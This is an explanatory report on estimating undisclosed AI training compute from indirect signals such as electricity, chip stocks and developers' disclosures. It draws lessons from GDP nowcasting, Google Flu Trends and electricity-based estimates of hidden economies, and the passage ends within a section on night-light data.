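# Nowcasting Undisclosed AI Training: What Electricity, Chip Sales and Hiring Data Can and Cannot Show

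## What would it mean to nowcast AI training?

Nowcasting uses signals that are available early to estimate something that is happening now but that nobody has yet measured or published. Meteorologists use it to estimate where a storm is and where it will be in an hour, and economists use it to estimate growth in the current quarter weeks before the statistical office has a figure. Large AI training runs are a natural candidate for nowcasting because their developers seldom say how much computing a model took or when the work began. But developers need chips, electricity and engineers, and Shavit (2023) noted in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that training at this scale leaves "a large physical and logistical footprint".

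Outsiders have practical reasons to want to know how much computing went into training each new model. Some laws impose duties on developers once a model's training passes a set amount of computing, and proposed treaties on AI would need a way to check that the parties keep to their limits. Much of the public debate about how fast AI is advancing, and why, also depends on this figure, which only the developers know.

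### From the weather to the economy

The word "nowcasting" comes from meteorology. According to Schmid, Wang and Harou's *Nowcasting Guidelines* (2019), the meteorologist Keith Browning first defined it in 1981 as a detailed description of the current weather plus a prediction of changes over the next few hours. A working group of the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) set the limit at six hours in 2010, while WMO's *Definitions of Meteorological Forecasting Ranges* allows only two. In the basic method for rain, a radar scans the sky every few minutes, and software compares the latest images to work out which way the rain is moving and shifts the pattern forward along that path. Full physical simulations of the atmosphere are more sophisticated but take too long to run when a warning has to go out in minutes.

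Economists borrowed the word "nowcasting" from weather forecasting, but their problem is harder. Weather forecasters know what the weather is today, whereas economists have to forecast the present and even the recent past, as Modugno, Reichlin and colleagues pointed out in *Nowcasting with Daily Data* (2012). The United States and the United Kingdom publish their first estimate of gross domestic product (GDP) about a month after the quarter ends, and the euro area takes two to three weeks longer, according to *Now-casting and the real-time data flow* (Bańbura, Giannone and colleagues, 2013). Until then, economists can use surveys, monthly industrial output and other early figures that tend to move with GDP. Each of these is a proxy signal, meaning something observable that moves with the hidden quantity.

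Unlike a forecaster, who estimates a future event, someone nowcasting last quarter's GDP estimates something that has already happened but has not yet been measured. Statisticians later publish a figure that is imprecise and subject to revision, but it serves as ground truth, meaning a later or better measurement against which anyone can check the estimate.

AI training mostly lacks that last step. A developer can release a model without ever disclosing what went into it, and outsiders may not learn about runs it abandons. An economist with a bad method finds out within weeks and can fix it, but someone nowcasting secret training runs could keep using a bad method for years.

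### What a training run is

A language model is a very large set of numbers called parameters, and a training run is one continuous process that adjusts them using data. The chips take a batch of text, calculate how badly the model predicts it, change each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and move on to the next batch. In 2023, Shavit described large runs as using hundreds or thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months to make thousands or millions of these updates. Chip counts have since grown a great deal. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, by the research group Epoch AI, puts the cluster behind Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's xAI, at the equivalent of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

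In pretraining, the first and usually longest stage, the model learns to predict large amounts of data. Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts tasks, and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes this second stage as the one that teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants. Kaplan is chief science officer at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

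Two other activities use the same kinds of chips. Inference is running a finished model to produce answers, as when someone types a question into a chatbot. Experiments are trial runs that help researchers decide how to build the next model, and many of them yield nothing useful. In this report, "final training run" means the run that produces a released model, as distinct from inference and experiments.

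### The units

"Compute" can mean computing capacity or the amount of calculation done with it, and people often confuse the two. The basic unit of calculation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Capacity is measured in FLOP per second, and the size of a training run in total FLOP.

For example, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips, each capable of around 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, for a total capacity of about 7.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the GPT-4 cluster would have needed just over two years at peak speed to train it. In practice it would have needed longer, because no run keeps its chips at peak speed throughout. The share of peak speed that a run achieves is its utilization.

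Chips also differ greatly in speed, so their number alone is a poor measure of computing power. Analysts convert a mix of chips into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same total peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format common in AI work.

A data center's electricity use can be measured as IT power, which is what the computers draw, or as total power, which also includes cooling and other overheads. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of total power to IT power, so a site that draws 130 megawatts to run 100 megawatts of computers has a PUE of 1.3. A figure in megawatts could refer to either measure, so readers have to check which one it is.

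Compute can also grow faster than power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI's capacity rose from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, a little under tenfold. Over the same two years, Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's compute rose about 17-fold, from 103,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Newer chips do more calculation per watt, so a power reading is of limited use unless one knows which chips are drawing the power.

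### What developers publish and what they keep back

The leading developers have recently become more open about the progress of their models. They remain guarded about the runs that produced them.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on November 22, disclosed OpenAI's record of pretraining loss. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Roughly, it rises as the model gives lower probability to the words that actually come next. Perplexity is the same measure on a different scale. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admitted that the figures give competitors a clearer view of where the company stands. Kaplan responded on December 4 with Anthropic's own curve, remarking that "Labs rarely share this kind of data".

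Outsiders analysed the OpenAI figures within two days. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to the published figures, leaving out a model that OpenAI labelled as internal. In these fits, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

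That is valuable information about the pace of AI, but it does not show how much compute OpenAI used. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the measure leaves out everything after pretraining, and that differences in data and in how models divide up text make scores hard to compare between companies. A worse problem for a nowcaster is that loss can fall because a company used more compute or because it found a more efficient way to train, and the curve alone does not show which.

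The recipe can greatly change how much compute a model needs. Magic, a small developer, reports in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* that it matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model whose parameters anyone can download, with about one-fiftieth of the FLOP. An outsider who inferred equal compute from equal performance would have been wrong by a factor of fifty. Magic also shows that a developer can disclose its training compute. It says its run used around half of GPT-3's pretraining compute and cost about $0.5 million, though a company that size gives away less by publishing such figures than OpenAI would.

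Dates are even scarcer, and outsiders almost never learn a run's planned start in advance. In a recent exception, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced that Anthropic, which Amodei heads, had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The announcement did not give the run's size.

In September 2026, Epoch AI wrote that OpenAI was the only leading developer to have directly disclosed its capacity over time, measured in electrical power.

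AI developers generally do not disclose how much compute they use for training, which is the quantity at issue here. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), by Percy Liang, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose, and the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Some of that drop may reflect the 2025 edition's new questions and newly included companies, but training compute was among the subjects on which companies were most opaque. For example, according to Stanford University (2025), Meta released no technical report for its flagship Llama 4, and Google published its report on Gemini 2.5 well after releasing the model.

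### Four things one might be trying to estimate

"How much compute is going into AI training?" sounds like a single question, but people who ask it may want any of four different numbers:

1. the world's stock of AI chips;
2. one developer's share of that stock, whether it owns the chips or rents them;
3. the part of that share that goes to training;
4. a single training run, with its size in FLOP and its start and end dates.

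Each item on the list is harder to observe than the one before, because it depends on one more decision that a company makes in private. A signal that works well for the first item can be useless for the last, so electricity use, satellite images, chip sales and hiring each need to be tested against all four.

AI chips are physical goods that somebody manufactured and sold, but no single register lists them all. The main worry in estimating the world's stock is therefore coverage, the share of all existing AI compute that a database of known sites or owners accounts for.

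Estimating how much of the stock one developer uses is hard, because ownership is a poor guide to use. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent it from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Google DeepMind uses part of its parent company's very large fleet, and Google decides how much it gets. SpaceX, which now runs the former xAI business as SpaceXAI, rents out some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, its competitors in AI. Even when a building is well documented, outsiders often do not know for sure who is using the computers inside.

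Epoch AI's figures for December 2025 show the effect. Its 90% credible interval (the range it gives a 90% chance of containing the true value) is 1.0 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents for Google DeepMind, but only 551,000 to 700,000 for SpaceXAI.

Even an exact figure for a developer's total compute would not show how much goes to training. Epoch AI concludes from reported figures that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research and development (R&D). Epoch had earlier estimated that most of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to research and experiments, with a smaller part going to final training runs. If that still held in 2025, final training runs used less than a quarter of OpenAI's compute. Someone who knew the total and assumed that all of it went into the next flagship model would overestimate that model's training compute by a factor of more than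 four.

A single training run is the hardest thing to nowcast, because a developer can use the same total number of chips in different ways. According to Epoch AI, a developer with a million H100-equivalents could carry out dozens of runs the size of GPT-4's at once, or use most of those chips to train one much larger model.

At this level, outsiders' work is closer to detective work than to statistics. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) tried to work out the timing of OpenAI's recent runs from public hints. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model known as Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research bearing fruit at once. From the labels on OpenAI's loss chart, gw guessed that GPT-6.2 Astra, or an internal model sharing its pretraining, had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. That would put five to six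 months between Spud and the later model. This timeline is plausible, since outside estimates usually give the very largest runs three to four months.

The guess is sensible, and gw does not claim to be certain of it. But a gap of five or six months would fit a two-month run or two overlapping runs just as well, and the hints don't indicate how many chips were involved.

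## How do economists estimate growth before the official figure exists?

Much of the data used to calculate GDP comes out before the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) publishes its first estimate for the quarter. The jobs report for one month appears on the first Friday of the next, retail sales follow in the middle of the month, and full figures on foreign trade take about five weeks. So on a given day a nowcaster may have three months of data on jobs, two on retail sales and only one on trade. O’Keeffe and Petrova (2025), in *Component-Based Dynamic Factor Nowcast Model*, list this uneven timing among the main difficulties of nowcasting. The agencies also revise their figures after first publishing them.

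US growth figures are annual rates, which show how much the economy would grow if it kept up the quarter's pace for a year. Growth of 0.5% in a quarter therefore appears as about 2%, and errors also look about four times as large.

### Bridge equations and mixed-frequency regression

The simplest tool is the bridge equation, a regression that links one quarterly figure to monthly data on the same activity. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta (the Atlanta Fed), part of the US central bank, uses bridge equations in its nowcast, GDPNow, and credits many of them to the Nobel laureate Lawrence Klein.

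GDPNow's developer, Patrick Higgins, works through an example in *Forecasting Challenges in Turbulent Times*. As Higgins (2025) shows there, growth in business investment in buildings, leaving out mines and wells, tracks growth in monthly construction spending almost exactly. The correlation from 1985 to mid-2025 was 0.97. The equation is:

growth in investment = 0.95 + 0.97 × growth in construction spending

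This is a very good bridge, since a perfect one would have 0 in place of 0.95 and 1 in place of 0.97. In early October 2025, construction spending looked likely to fall at an annual rate of 6.8% in the third quarter, which the equation converted into a 5.6% fall in investment.

But the 6.8% was partly a forecast. Only July's construction figures were out, and a bridge equation needs all three months of the quarter, so forecasters have to predict the other two first.

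Mixed-frequency regression can skip that step. It relates the quarterly figure directly to the available monthly values, giving each its own weight, but this can require too many weights. Babii, Ghysels and Striaukas (2020), in *Machine Learning Time Series Regressions With an Application to Nowcasting*, give the example of 35 monthly indicators over the past four quarters, which would need 420 weights. When they wrote, the United States had fewer than 300 quarterly GDP growth figures since the Second World War. A regression with more weights than observations can fit the past perfectly and still predict badly.

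The usual remedy, MIDAS (mixed data sampling), makes the weights on successive months follow a smooth curve, so the analyst estimates only the few numbers that describe it. Babii and colleagues added a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful indicators to zero. This let them include topics from *Wall Street Journal* articles alongside ordinary statistics, and their nowcasts matched or beat those of the New York Fed.

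### The dynamic factor model

In 2008 the economists Domenico Giannone, Lucrezia Reichlin and David Small published a nowcasting method that central banks around the world have since taken up. It relies on the fact that most of an economy rises and falls together. When firms hire more people they usually produce more as well, and households spend more. A dynamic factor model therefore assumes that a few unobserved common factors, which change over time, drive many indicators. It has two equations:

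indicators = loadings × factors + noise, or xₜ = Λfₜ + eₜ

factors = carry-over × past factors + shocks, or fₜ = Afₜ₋₁ + uₜ

Here xₜ is the list of all the indicators in month t, and fₜ is the much shorter list of factors. The loadings, Λ, measure how strongly each indicator responds to each factor. The noise, eₜ, is the movement specific to each indicator, such as the effect of a strike at a car plant. In the second equation, A determines how much of last month's factors persists into this month, and uₜ is the new part of this month's factors.

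The New York Fed's version, the Staff Nowcast, uses 35 data series going back to January 1985. *The New York Fed Staff Nowcast 2.0* (Almuzara, Baker and colleagues, 2023) describes one "global" factor that affects all 35 series and three narrower factors that affect only surveys, the labor market or prices. A fifth factor operates only from March to September 2020, to absorb the effects of the pandemic. Because GDP is one of the 35 series, economists can use their estimates of the factors to estimate GDP before the official figure is published.

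An algorithm called the Kalman filter estimates the factors. It goes through the months in order, predicting every series from the factors and then correcting the factors using whichever series have come out. A missing figure adds no correction, so the method works well with data that arrive at different times.

The model also has to convert monthly growth into quarterly growth. For the first quarter, O’Keeffe and Petrova give this approximation:

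Q1 growth ≈ ⅓ November + ⅔ December + January + ⅔ February + ⅓ March

The weights follow from comparing one quarter's average level with the previous quarter's. A rise in January lifts all three months of the new quarter, while a rise in March lifts only the last. A rise in December lifts the whole new quarter but also one month of the old one, so it counts for two-thirds as much as a rise in January. Some of the first quarter's growth therefore comes from increases before the quarter begins.

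### How a new number changes the estimate

Each time a statistic comes out, the nowcast moves according to a simple rule:

new estimate = old estimate + weight × (published figure − predicted figure)

The part in brackets is the surprise, which the New York Fed calls "news". Good figures can lower a nowcast if the model had predicted even better ones, and a figure that matches the prediction leaves it unchanged. In the July 7, 2023 update, for instance, disappointing manufacturing surveys and trade figures lowered the Staff Nowcast by 0.6 percentage points.

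The weight depends on how uncertain the old estimate is and how noisy the new indicator is. Suppose that the nowcast is 2.0% with a standard error of 1.0, and that a new indicator, taken alone, implies growth of 3.0%, also with a standard error of 1.0. A variance is the square of a standard error, so both variances are 1. The best weight is the old estimate's variance divided by the sum of the two:

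weight = 1 ÷ (1 + 1) = 0.5

new estimate = 2.0 + 0.5 × (3.0 − 2.0) = 2.5%

new variance = (1 × 1) ÷ (1 + 1) = 0.5, so the new standard error is √0.5 ≈ 0.71

If the indicator were noisier, with a standard error of 2.0, its weight would drop to 1 ÷ (1 + 4) = 0.2. The estimate would move only to 2.2%, and its standard error would shrink only to 0.89.

This calculation assumes that the two errors are independent. Suppose a second indicator also implies 3.0%, with the same standard error. Applying the rule again gives 2.67% with a standard error of 0.58. But if the second indicator has the same error as the first, it adds no information, and the estimate should stay at 2.5%. A nowcaster who overlooks this will be too confident in the estimate, as would anyone who made the same mistake when combining signals of AI compute.

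In a real factor model, the surprise is measured in the indicator's own units, such as thousands of jobs, so the weight also converts it into points of GDP growth. The weights change during the quarter. O'Keeffe and Petrova found that surveys of businesses and consumers matter most at the start, when little else is available, and their weight falls to zero by the end, when harder data have replaced them.

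### GDPNow and the Staff Nowcast

By its accounting definition, GDP is consumption plus investment, government spending and exports, minus imports, plus the change in firms' inventories. The Staff Nowcast treats GDP as one more series that moves with the common factors, rather than using this definition. GDPNow follows the definition closely. It estimates 13 components, using much of the same data as the BEA, and adds them up. According to the Atlanta Fed's *GDPNow* page, nobody adjusts the result by hand.

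GDPNow also contains a factor model, but uses it only to fill in missing months. In the construction example, the factor's estimated value for September, as of October 2025, was −0.31, on a scale with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The factor has a coefficient of 10.62 in Higgins's equation for construction spending, so this value lowered the predicted annualized growth for September by about 3.3 percentage points. The prediction then went into the bridge equation.

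GDPNow takes a weighted average of the bridge forecast and a second one that uses only past quarterly GDP data. For business structures, the bridge forecast had a weight of 21% at the end of July, before any of the quarter's construction data existed, and 88% by early October. Federal spending is harder to follow month by month, and its bridge forecast had reached a weight of only 38% by then.

The same news can move estimates from the two approaches in opposite directions. In September 2025 a trade report showed a jump in imports. GDPNow subtracts imports, so its estimate of trade's contribution to growth fell by more than 0.4 points. The Staff Nowcast rose slightly, because Americans have historically imported more when the economy is doing well. Both changes make sense, but GDPNow's is right only if the imported goods also appear elsewhere in the data, as spending or inventories, while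 the Staff Nowcast's depends on people importing for the usual reasons.

Neither held in early 2025, when companies were stockpiling foreign goods before new tariffs took effect. On April 18 the Staff Nowcast for the first quarter was 2.58%, while an experimental New York Fed model that O'Keeffe and Petrova had built to respect the accounting definition was at −3.16%. The BEA's first figure was −0.3%, so each had missed by nearly three points, in opposite directions. Before that figure came out, O'Keeffe and Petrova had also calculated that their model would give −0.79% if all the unexpected imports had gone into inventories. That was close to the BEA's figure, but the calculation depended on knowing why companies were importing, and the model had no data on that.

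### How accurate are they?

In the years before the pandemic, GDPNow's final estimate for each quarter missed the BEA's first figure by an average of about half a percentage point in either direction. That is accurate enough to distinguish 1% growth from 3%, but not 2% from 2.5%. Higgins and McTier, in *An Evaluation of GDP Nowcasts during the Pandemic*, found that economists surveyed by the *Wall Street Journal* were about as accurate.

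From the start of the pandemic to early 2022, the average error rose to 1.9 points for GDPNow and 1.7 for the surveyed economists. GDPNow's estimates for the second and fourth quarters of 2021 were close mainly because large errors in different components happened to cancel.

Accuracy has since improved, but not to its old level. Higgins (2025) reports in *Challenges in Forecasting GDP Growth Last Quarter and This Quarter* that, since 2021, forecasts made 20 days before the official release have been only about as accurate as those made 80 days before it used to be.

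| Nowcast | Quarters | Typical error of the final estimate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| GDPNow | 2014 Q2 to 2019 Q4 | 0.51 (average absolute) |
| GDPNow | 2021 Q1 to 2025 Q1 | 0.65 (average absolute) |
| Staff Nowcast 2.0 | 2006 Q2 to 2019 Q4 | 1.1 (root mean square) |
| Staff Nowcast 2.0 | 2020 Q4 to 2023 Q1 | 2.8 (root mean square) |

The two measures are not directly comparable, because a root mean square gives extra weight to large errors. The first quarter of 2022 alone accounts for about 40% of the Staff Nowcast's squared error in the last row. For that quarter, the Staff Nowcast gives 4.1% and GDPNow's estimate was 0.4%, while the official figure was −1.4%.

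The Staff Nowcast figures are also reconstructions. The New York Fed suspended the original model in September 2021, because the pandemic had caused far larger swings in the data than any before, and launched a revised version two years later. The new model allows the size of typical shocks to change over time and treats extreme readings as outliers. Almuzara and colleagues then calculated what it would have estimated in earlier quarters, using only the data available at the time.

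Even this improved version produced an impossible estimate in the spring of 2020. After the April jobs figures, it put second-quarter growth at an annual rate of −143.1%. Output can't fall by more than 100%, but the model has no such floor. Its final estimate was −36.6%, against an official −32.9%. That is respectable for such a quarter, but the model's 68% probability band was by then only 2.8 points wide, and the official figure fell well outside it. The reconstruction also makes the model look better than it would have at the time, because it includes a pandemic factor that nobody would have thought to add in advance.

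The official figure is also an estimate. For the last quarter of 2008, during the financial crisis, the BEA first put growth at −3.8%, then revised it to −6.3% two months later. The reconstructed Staff Nowcast of −2.6% looks tolerably close to the first figure but far from the second.

GDPNow missed again in the first quarter of 2026, when its final estimate was 0.8 percentage points below the BEA's first growth figure of 2.0%, according to the Atlanta Fed (2026). As of November 25, GDPNow put growth in the current quarter at 2.9%.

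### The gold imports of 2025

On February 28, 2025, GDPNow's estimate for the first quarter dropped from 2.3% to −1.5%, and the financial press began to discuss a recession. The main cause was a surge in gold imports. Owners were moving bars from foreign vaults to American ones before tariffs could apply to them (Pendered 2025, *GDPNow*). Gold imports had typically been $1 billion to $4 billion a month, but they reached about $13 billion in December and more than $32 billion in January.

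Imports normally cancel out in the GDP accounts. If someone buys a foreign car, its price is added to consumption and subtracted as an import. An imported gold bar that moves from one vault to another never appears as consumption or inventory, so subtracting it would show a fall in production that never happened. The BEA therefore leaves such gold out of GDP, as the economics newsletter The Overshoot pointed out at the time, but GDPNow subtracted it.

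The gold was hard to find in the trade data. The early trade report groups gold bars with other industrial supplies. The full report, a week later, has a line for gold, but the customs classification puts these bars under "finished metal shapes", so that line barely moved. The surge was visible in a separate BEA table and in Swiss export statistics. The Atlanta Fed (2025) notes that Swiss gold exports to the United States rose from under $400 million a month in early 2024 to $17.2 billion in January 2025. A person reading the news could have worked out what was happening before the model had usable data on it.

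The Atlanta Fed's policy is not to change the model's code during a quarter. It had made one exception, for the pandemic in 2020. It made another on March 6, when it began publishing a gold-free version alongside the standard one. The gold-free version replaced the standard one on April 30.

Adjusting for gold closed only part of the gap. GDPNow's last standard estimate was −2.7% and its last gold-free estimate was −1.5%, compared with the official figure of −0.3%. Most of the remaining gap came from inventories, which added 2.25 points to growth in the BEA's figures but only 0.30 in GDPNow's. Imports of medicines had surged, and the usual inventory survey had not picked them up, so the BEA's statisticians added their own adjustment. Higgins cites an estimate that this adjustment added 1.2 points to growth. No model could have found it in the monthly data, because it was a judgment made inside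 the agency.

Precious metals may have distorted GDPNow again within the year. In January 2026 its estimate for the previous quarter climbed to 5.4%. Cetina, in *Is Atlanta Fed GDPNow broken again?*, blamed a jump in exports of gold and other metals such as silver and platinum, and suggested the earlier fix had been too narrow. The final estimate, in February, was 3.0%, according to Economist Writing Every Day's *GDP Forecasts for 2025Q4* (2026).

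### When the data stopped

The US government shut down on October 1, 2025, and its statistical agencies stopped publishing most of their data. The Bureau of Economic Analysis did not publish its first estimate of third-quarter GDP, due October 30, or its second, due November 26.

The Atlanta Fed decided to keep to its schedule but skip any update for which it had no new monthly data. Private surveys were still being published, and its October 7 estimate used just one new release, a survey of service companies, investingLive (2025) reported. According to Fox Business' *Government shutdown blocks key GDP data release*, GDPNow put third-quarter growth at 3.9% at the end of October, far above the Staff Nowcast's 2.35%, which came with a 50% chance of a figure between 1.32% and 3.41%.

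Nobody could tell which estimate was closer until December 23, when the BEA published the official figure of 4.3%. GDPNow's last estimate had been 3.5%, as FRED's *GDPNow* series shows. That was further from the official figure than its October estimates, although it was based on more data.

O'Trakoun (2025) explains in *Phantom Figures* that some of the missing data will never exist, because the government's statisticians cancelled October's consumer price index and will not go back to collect the household survey that produces the unemployment rate. The Cleveland Fed, which nowcasts inflation, filled the gap by using its own model's estimates for October as inputs for later months. This was sensible for one month, but if it went on for long, the model's inputs would increasingly be its own estimates, with nothing to correct them.

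### What makes it work

GDP nowcasting depends on five conditions:

1. The target has an exact definition. The BEA publishes a handbook on how it calculates each component, and GDPNow copies much of it.
2. An official figure keeps arriving, normally every quarter. The 2025 shutdown delayed one by less than eight weeks.
3. There are decades of history in which the same indicators and the same target appear side by side.
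4. The relations between them are fairly stable.
5. Nobody is trying to mislead the model.

The fourth condition fails most often in practice. The coefficient linking GDPNow's factor to its value a month earlier fell from 0.39 before the pandemic to 0.22 by October 2025. Economists can re-estimate such a coefficient because the second and third conditions still hold, so they have a long record to compare with and new official figures to check whether the repair worked. Nowcasts outside economics, such as Google's attempt to track flu through web searches, have often had less data to work with, as have estimates of economic output from satellite images of lights at night.

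The fifth condition is easy to overlook because economists can usually take it for granted. The people who shipped gold to New York in early 2025 wanted to avoid a tariff and had no interest in GDPNow, but their shipments still lowered its final estimate by more than a percentage point.

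## How well have indirect signals measured hidden or misreported activity?

Economists can check their GDP nowcasts every quarter, but estimates of hidden or misreported activity may go unchecked for decades, and some are never checked. In several cases, researchers were eventually able to compare the estimates with better measurements. The estimates that held up used a signal that was physically linked to the hidden quantity and stayed in a constant ratio to it.

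### Searches and the flu

People often search online for cars or unemployment benefits before their purchases or claims appear in official statistics. US car sales for March come out about halfway through April, so Varian and Choi (2009), in *Predicting the Present with Google Trends*, suggested using searches from the first weeks of March to estimate them sooner. Both worked at Google, Varian as chief economist. Choi and Varian (2011), in a full paper with the same title, extended the idea to unemployment claims, travel and consumer confidence.

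Varian and Choi used searches to supplement older data. In Google's *Predicting Initial Claims for Unemployment Benefits*, adding searches to a model based only on past claims cut the average error of its one-week-ahead forecasts by 15.74%. Later results were more mixed. In *Nowcasting unemployment rate and new car sales in south-western Europe*, searches improved unemployment nowcasts in Portugal, France and Italy but not in the fourth country studied. Searches did little to improve predictions of car sales, Varian and Choi's first example.

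Google Flu Trends was more ambitious because it relied on searches alone. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes the share of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness, but its figures arrive about two weeks late. Google's engineers compared 50 million search terms with 1,152 of the CDC's past figures and kept 45 that matched well. At launch, their estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with CDC figures they had not used to build the model.

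Google Flu Trends used searches that correlated with flu as strongly as construction spending correlates with investment in buildings, a relationship GDPNow relies on. But spending on a new office block is investment in buildings, more or less by definition, whereas a search for cough medicine only tends to accompany the flu. With 50 million candidate search terms, some will also match by luck. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of matching, about 50 would. Many other things also peak in winter, and the engineers had to remove searches about high school basketball by hand. The model was partly detecting winter rather than flu, so it completely missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which began outside the usual season.

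Google revised its Flu Trends model that year. From August 2011 the model overestimated the flu in 100 out of 108 weeks, and in early 2013 its estimate was more than double the CDC's figure. Projecting forward from three-week-old CDC data would have been more accurate. The searches did contain some information, since combining Flu Trends with a projection from old CDC data gave an average error of 0.232 percentage points, compared with 0.311 for the projection alone and 0.486 for Flu Trends alone.

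Google's repeated changes to its search engine are a likelier cause of the model's errors than the usual explanation, which was that alarming news coverage led healthy people to search for flu symptoms. News coverage may have contributed, but the errors lasted two years, and the model had performed well during earlier flu scares. Google reported in June 2011 that it had begun suggesting related searches, and in February 2012 that it was offering possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as "fever" or "cough". Both changes could increase searches about the flu even if no more people were ill. Searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell the flu from a cold, rose and fell with the model's errors. But Google never published the model's 45 search terms, so outsiders could not confirm the explanation.

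Google adjusted the model again in 2013, but Live Science's *Data Fail! How Google Flu Trends Fell Way Short* reported that an early look at the next flu season suggested the problem remained. The error was detectable because the CDC kept publishing its own figures. Without them, Flu Trends might have kept overstating flu levels by a factor of two without giving anyone a clear reason to doubt its estimates.

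### Electricity and the unofficial economy

Electricity is a more reliable signal than search terms because a factory can't run without power. It therefore appealed to economists studying the former Soviet Union in the 1990s, where a large part of the economy had gone off the books to avoid taxes and permits. Ukrainian firms surveyed in 1994 typically paid $217 in unofficial fees for each export license.

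Kaufmann and Kaliberda (1996), in *Integrating the Unofficial Economy into the Dynamics of Post-Socialist Economies*, started from the observation that electricity use and total output usually grow at about the same rate. They therefore treated the change in electricity use as the change in total output, official and unofficial together. Whatever official GDP did not account for had to be unofficial. Their method amounts to this formula:

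unofficial share = 1 − (1 − starting share) × official GDP ÷ electricity use

Official GDP and electricity use are both relative to their levels in 1989. For the starting share, Kaufmann and Kaliberda took 12% from earlier research on the Soviet economy. By 1994 Ukraine's official GDP had fallen to about 44% of its 1989 level, but its electricity use had fallen only to about 75%:

unofficial share = 1 − 0.88 × 0.44 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 0.48

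So nearly half of Ukraine's economy was missing from the official figures. Two versions of the estimate that more cautiously assumed Ukraine had become less efficient in its use of power gave 46% and 44%. Surveys also suggested a large unofficial economy. Firms outside the state sector put their own unofficial activity at 47% to 59% of the total, though state firms admitted to less.

This method can mislead because the amount of electricity used per unit of output can change. Suppose a factory uses 30% of its power for heating, lighting and other needs that don't vary with output. If output halves, electricity use falls by only 35%. The formula would then count nearly a quarter of the factory's remaining output as hidden, even if none was. Ukraine's official output had more than halved, so this effect could have been large. Other changes, such as higher electricity prices or a shift from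 steelmaking to shops, have the opposite effect. Kaufmann and Kaliberda listed biases in both directions and assumed, in their main version, that they roughly cancelled out.

That assumption did not hold up well. *Electricity Intensity and Hidden Economy in Post-Socialist Countries*, a comparison of 18 countries, attributed differences in electricity use per unit of output more to recorded changes in the structure of each economy than to hidden activity. Feige and Urban, in *Estimating the Size and Growth of Unrecorded Economic Activity in Transition Countries*, then repeated the method with revised data and extended the estimates to 2001. For ten countries, including Poland, Estonia and Kazakhstan, the estimated size of the unofficial economy was negative in some years.

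With a starting share of 12%, the formula gives a negative answer once official GDP has grown about 14% more than electricity use, because 0.88 × 1.14 is just over 1. This can happen in a country that shifts from steelmaking to banking, without any change in how much activity people hide.

A higher starting share removes many of the negative results, but nobody knows the correct share. For Ukraine in 1989, Feige and Urban cite estimates from 6.6% to 25.3%. Using the highest, they put Ukraine's unofficial share in 1999 at 57%, while government statisticians, using new accounting rules, put it at 17%. The official figure consists of adjustments for activity that the statisticians could not observe directly, so it is not ground truth. Still, a method that can be off by 40 points is of little use for measuring the size of an unofficial economy.

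Feige and Urban thought the method could at least track growth, but their own table is a reason for caution there too. It shows Romania's unofficial economy shrinking by an average of 247.5% a year.

### Chinese growth

Energy data also started a long argument about China's official growth figures. In *What Is Happening to China's GDP Statistics?* (2001), the economist Thomas Rawski pointed out that official GDP had grown by 24.7% between 1997 and 2000 while energy use had fallen by 12.8%. Other fast-growing Asian economies had used more energy as they grew, and Rawski inferred that some of China's reported output did not exist. Economists had drawn the opposite inference about Ukraine, where electricity use had fallen by less than official output, and concluded that some output was hidden.

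Defenders of the official figures replied that China was closing wasteful factories and that the energy data might be wrong. The government had ordered many small coal mines to shut, and those that stayed open had good reason to hide their output. China's statisticians later revised energy use for those years upward, and the fall disappeared. Much of Rawski's most striking evidence had therefore come from faulty energy data. The revision did not prove the GDP figures right, because growth of almost 25% with little extra energy was still unusual.

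Some later researchers concluded that China was growing faster than it reported. In *China's GDP Growth May Be Understated*, Clark, Pinkovskiy and Sala-i-Martin (2017) combined indicators such as electricity use, rail freight and bank lending. They used the brightness of China's lights at night to decide how much weight to give each indicator, so that the weights would not rely on official GDP.

### Lights at night

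Economists like satellite images of lights because governments can't easily alter them. Henderson, Storeygard and Weil (2012), in *Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space*, compared lights with GDP in 188 countries from 1992 to 2008. When a country's lights grew by 10%, its GDP typically grew by about 3%. They combined this estimate with official growth, giving less weight to the noisier measure, as nowcasters do with a new indicator. For countries with poor statistics, the two got roughly equal weight. Myanmar, for example, reported growth of 8.6% a year, but the estimate from its lights was only 3.4%.

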